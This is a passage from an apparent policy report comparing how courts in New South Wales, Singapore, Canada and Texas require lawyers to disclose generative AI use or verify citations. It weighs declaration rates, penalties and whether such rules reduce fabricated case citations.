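The Supreme Court of New South Wales's practice note *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence (Gen AI)* (2025) took effect on 3 February 2025. According to the interim report, anyone who has used AI to prepare written submissions must verify in the submissions that all citations and legal references exist, are accurate and are relevant to the case. Affidavits and witness statements must state that AI was not used to generate their content.

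The judge learns that the lawyer claims to have checked the law, but not which AI tool the lawyer used or which paragraphs it affected. A lawyer who cites an invented case and falsely claims to have checked it has made two untrue statements to the court.

In October 2026 the Council recommended a rule to safeguard witness evidence that is close to the one in New South Wales. It did not recommend anything like the New South Wales rule that has lawyers vouch for the citations in their submissions. New South Wales has both rules, so the Council didn't have to choose between them.

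The Supreme Court of NSW (2025) amended the practice note shortly before it took effect and announced matching changes to the state's civil procedure rules. The Local Court of NSW's *Practice Note* adopted it, including any future amendments, for all proceedings in that court from 12 January 2026. The Law Society of NSW's *Court Protocols on AI* (2026) still listed it as current in May. Judges evidently find the rule workable, but no court in the state appears to have published figures on whether false citations have fallen.

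The main weakness is that lawyers have to verify their authorities only if they have used AI. The Upper Tribunal's form in England avoids this by requiring every legal representative to confirm the citations.

### Answering only when asked

Singapore does not require lawyers to declare AI use in advance. According to the interim report, its guidance allows AI, stresses accuracy and warns court users that they may have to declare that they complied with it. Because the documents lawyers file need not disclose AI use, a judge needs some reason to ask. A lawyer who answered falsely would be misleading the court directly. There appears to be no public record of how often Singapore's judges ask or what they find.

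English judges can already ask lawyers to confirm that they have checked AI research, so the Council's decision leaves England and Wales much closer to Singapore than to Texas. The Federal Court of Australia has taken a similar approach. Its *Notice to the Profession* (2026) announced a practice note on 16 April 2026 that emphasises existing legal and professional obligations. The Lawyer Mag's *Federal Court says it may compel disclosure of genAI use* (2026) reports that the court also expects parties to be open about AI use that might affect whether it can admit or use evidence.

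In the Provincial Court of British Columbia, lawyers and litigants must disclose the extent of their AI use when a judge asks (Mach, 2026, *Canadian Lawyer survey*). Those who don't may face costs, an adjournment, dismissal of the case or contempt proceedings.

### Canada's co-author test

The Federal Court of Canada, which reviews federal decisions and hears many immigration cases, introduced its declaration in December 2023 and revised it five months later. *The Use of Artificial Intelligence in Court Proceedings* (Federal Court, 2024) requires any document prepared for litigation that contains AI-generated content to say so in its first paragraph. The declaration can cover the whole document or only certain paragraphs.

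A declaration is necessary when AI's role "resembles that of a co-author", but not when AI only suggests changes to a person's own text and that person decides whether to make them. The court excluded expert reports because it understood that its existing rules already required experts to disclose AI use. It also promised not to hold a declaration against anyone.

The court acknowledged that lawyers already owed it duties, but thought it unfair to put extra responsibilities only on people representing themselves. The Council's working group did not have to address this objection because its terms of reference excluded litigants in person. The objection could become a problem if the Council later recommends a declaration for them, since they might reasonably ask why the opposing barrister is exempt.

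Alan Diner, one of the court's judges, said in a video that the court also wanted a single standard because its lawyers come from different parts of Canada, where their professional bodies may have different rules on AI (described in Schmitz, 2024, *Fed. Ct. judges take to YouTube to address bar’s & litigants’ non-disclosure*). That reason is weaker in England and Wales, where most advocates answer to one of two regulators.

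### One brief under five rules

Suppose a lawyer asks a chatbot for supporting cases and cites six in paragraphs 6 to 15 of a brief, but one of them does not exist.

| Court | What the lawyer must tell the court | Must the lawyer confirm the citations? |
|---|---|---|
| Northern District of Texas | That AI helped to prepare the brief | Not in the disclosure |
| Judge Arteaga, Pennsylvania | The tool, how the lawyer used it and the passages it produced | Yes |
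| New South Wales Supreme Court | That the authorities exist, are accurate and are relevant | Yes |
| Singapore | Nothing, unless the court asks | Only if the court asks |
| Federal Court of Canada | That AI generated content in paragraphs 6 to 15 | No, although the court urges lawyers to check |

Now suppose a colleague got the six cases from the chatbot and passed them on without mentioning it. The lawyer would believe that no AI was involved, so none of the five rules would prompt a declaration or a check. In Texas, the lawyer would also unknowingly give the court a false certificate. Something similar happened at Pinsent Masons, where two supervisors approved a letter without knowing that a junior solicitor had used AI.

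### Three or four declarations in a year

Very few people have obeyed the Canadian rule. By November 2024 the Federal Court had received two declarations, one in English and one in French, Schmitz reported. Chief Justice Paul Crampton put the figure for the whole of 2024 at "only three or four" out of almost 28,000 filings, as quoted in *‘If you're going to be using AI, we want to know’* in National, the Canadian Bar Association's magazine. The 28,000 seem to be cases, which can each involve several documents, so the share of documents with a declaration was probably even smaller.

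The total had barely changed by the following May, when the CBA's *Federal Courts Bench and Bar Committee Meeting Minutes* (2025) recorded four or five declarations. No later count appears to be public.

Crampton saw three possible explanations: people were not drafting with AI, they did not know about the rule, or they were deliberately ignoring it. If people were not drafting with AI, the low number of declarations would not be a problem, because there would have been almost nothing to declare.

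Low use of AI can't plausibly explain why there were so few declarations. For that to be the reason, AI would have to have written part of only about one filing in 7,000. If it had written part of one in 1,000, 28 filings would have needed a declaration, and no more than four had one. In a show of hands at an immigration law meeting, more than half of the people there said they used AI, according to the CBA minutes. That is a crude measure, and some of them may have used AI only in ways they did not have to declare. But even if only a small fraction had put AI-written text into their filings, the court should have received far more than five declarations.

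It is harder to tell how many people knew about the rule and ignored it. Diner's video had just over 400 views when Schmitz wrote about it, a few days after its release, so many lawyers may have been unaware of the rule. Others may have feared that a declaration would make the judge suspicious. The court had promised in May 2024 that declarations would not have this effect, but they remained rare, so either lawyers did not trust the promise or this fear was not the main obstacle.

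### A $100 penalty

Canada's Federal Court explained its rule before it began to penalise lawyers who broke it. In June 2025 an associate judge ordered an immigration lawyer to pay $100 personally for failing to disclose AI use, as Schmitz (2025) reported in *CJ Crampton says Federal Court ‘won’t hesitate’ to impose costs on lawyers*. It was the court's first personal costs order for this failure. That month the court also amended its practice guidelines to warn that failing to declare AI use could lead to costs or contempt proceedings, according to Bennett Jones' *Update Requirements and Guidelines From Canadian Regulators*.

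In October 2025, a few days before he retired, Crampton said the court would not hesitate to increase the amounts. The sum was only $100, but a lawyer may worry much more about being named in a judgment for citing fake cases.

The court discovered the lawyer's undeclared AI use because two of the cited cases were fake. A lawyer who uses AI, checks everything and declares nothing is very unlikely to be caught, because there is nothing false to find. The court can therefore enforce the declaration mainly against lawyers whose mistakes it could penalise anyway.

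The rule was still in force in September 2025, when the Federal Court's *Interim Principles and Guidelines on the Court's Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) referred parties to the 2024 notice. The court did not take part in Mach's 2026 survey of Canadian courts, so the survey contains no newer evidence on whether the threat of larger penalties has led to more declarations.

### Was the Council right about definition and delay?

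Canada's experience supports the Council's concern about defining which uses of AI count. The May 2024 notice contains several paragraphs on what lawyers must declare, and much of Diner's 14-and-a-half-minute video covers the same question. A representative of the intellectual property bar was still asking about it in May 2025, and according to the CBA minutes, changing uses of AI "continue to blur boundaries".

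Diner suggested that lawyers ask themselves, "Is AI doing something that I would have previously done myself?" Taken literally, this test would cover correcting spelling, which he said lawyers did not have to declare. He also exempted legal research software, but said that a lawyer who asks generative AI for the leading cases must declare it, even after checking that they all exist. A lawyer whose research software includes a chatbot could reasonably be unsure whether to declare using it.

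The Council did recommend declarations for witnesses and experts, with a test of whether AI "generated or influenced" the content. That test is broader than the Canadian rule, which covers content that AI directly created or generated. If lawyers struggled with the Canadian wording, the rule committee should expect witnesses to struggle with "influenced".

There is less evidence of delay. Canada's figures are almost no use for judging it, because five declarations could hardly have slowed a court with tens of thousands of cases. They do not show that declarations would be harmless if most lawyers made them.

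Texas has had two small disputes of the kind the Council feared. Law360's *Texas AI Disclosure Rule Applies To Briefs, Not Complaints, Judge Says* (2024) reports that in one, a judge held that the disclosure rule did not apply to a complaint, the document that starts a claim, so a man representing himself could not have broken the rule in his complaint.

The other arose in *Wilson*. The opposing lawyer filed a notice explaining his use of ChatGPT, and KIPP asked the judge to strike out part of it, saying that it contained new legal argument. The lawyer had to respond, and Kinkeade had to rule on the request, which he refused. But the notice was detailed and was written after the mistake came to light. A routine one-sentence declaration on the first page would have given KIPP much less to dispute. The false quotations caused more work than the notice did, because KIPP had to expose them and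 Wilson had to file her brief again.

AI use can also take up a court's time when disclosure is not in dispute. The British Columbia Court of Appeal told Mach that submissions prepared with generative AI tend to be longer and harder to authenticate. A declaration would not shorten them, but one that identified the generated passages might help the court decide what to check first.

### Have false citations fallen?

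None of these courts appears to have published how often false citations appeared before and after its rule, so it is unclear whether the rules work. The Canadian declaration can't have had much direct effect on filings, because so few people made one. It may still have prompted some lawyers to check their drafts or avoid AI, but the count of declarations would not show this.

Crampton wanted the declaration to alert opposing lawyers so that they would look up each citation "instead of just assuming" that the case existed. That could work well in an individual case. But when nearly everyone who uses AI fails to declare it, the absence of a declaration is no reason to check a document less carefully, and the sensible course is to check every document.

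Reminding lawyers of their duties has not solved the problem either. A local rule in the neighbouring Eastern District of Texas warns about generative AI and refers to the obligation to check its output. The court's *General Order 25-07 Amending Local Rules* (2025) records "an increasing number" of unchecked AI filings despite this warning. The court responded by making the rule more conspicuous and extending it to all litigants and to everything in a document. This is an awkward precedent for the Council's proposed practice direction, which would also restate lawyers' existing responsibilities. The increase may partly reflect wider use of AI, so it doesn't prove that the warning had no effect.

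The US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit (2026), which hears appeals from both Texas districts, recalled its earlier conclusion that existing rules were enough to deter the misuse of generative AI and that no specific rule was needed. Like the Council, it relied on general powers to discipline lawyers, but it judged that the existing rules were a sufficient deterrent without measuring their effect.

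Some Canadian courts make citations easier to check instead. The Quebec Court of Appeal encourages lawyers and litigants to link each authority to a credible source. A spokesperson told Mach that this reduces the risk of hallucinated citations, but the court gave no figures.

Mach (2026), in *GenAI is changing how self-represented parties engage with Canada’s courts*, reports that people without lawyers account for the vast majority of the decisions on trackers of AI hallucinations, and that there is too little data to show how widely they use AI. This makes comparisons between countries particularly difficult. A country could have more fake citations than England simply because more of its litigants represent themselves.

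The two Texas districts would make a better comparison. They are under the same appeal court, but one requires lawyers to disclose AI use and the other reminds them to check AI output. A researcher could look up every citation in a few hundred briefs filed by lawyers in each district before and after the rules took effect, though nobody seems to have done this yet.
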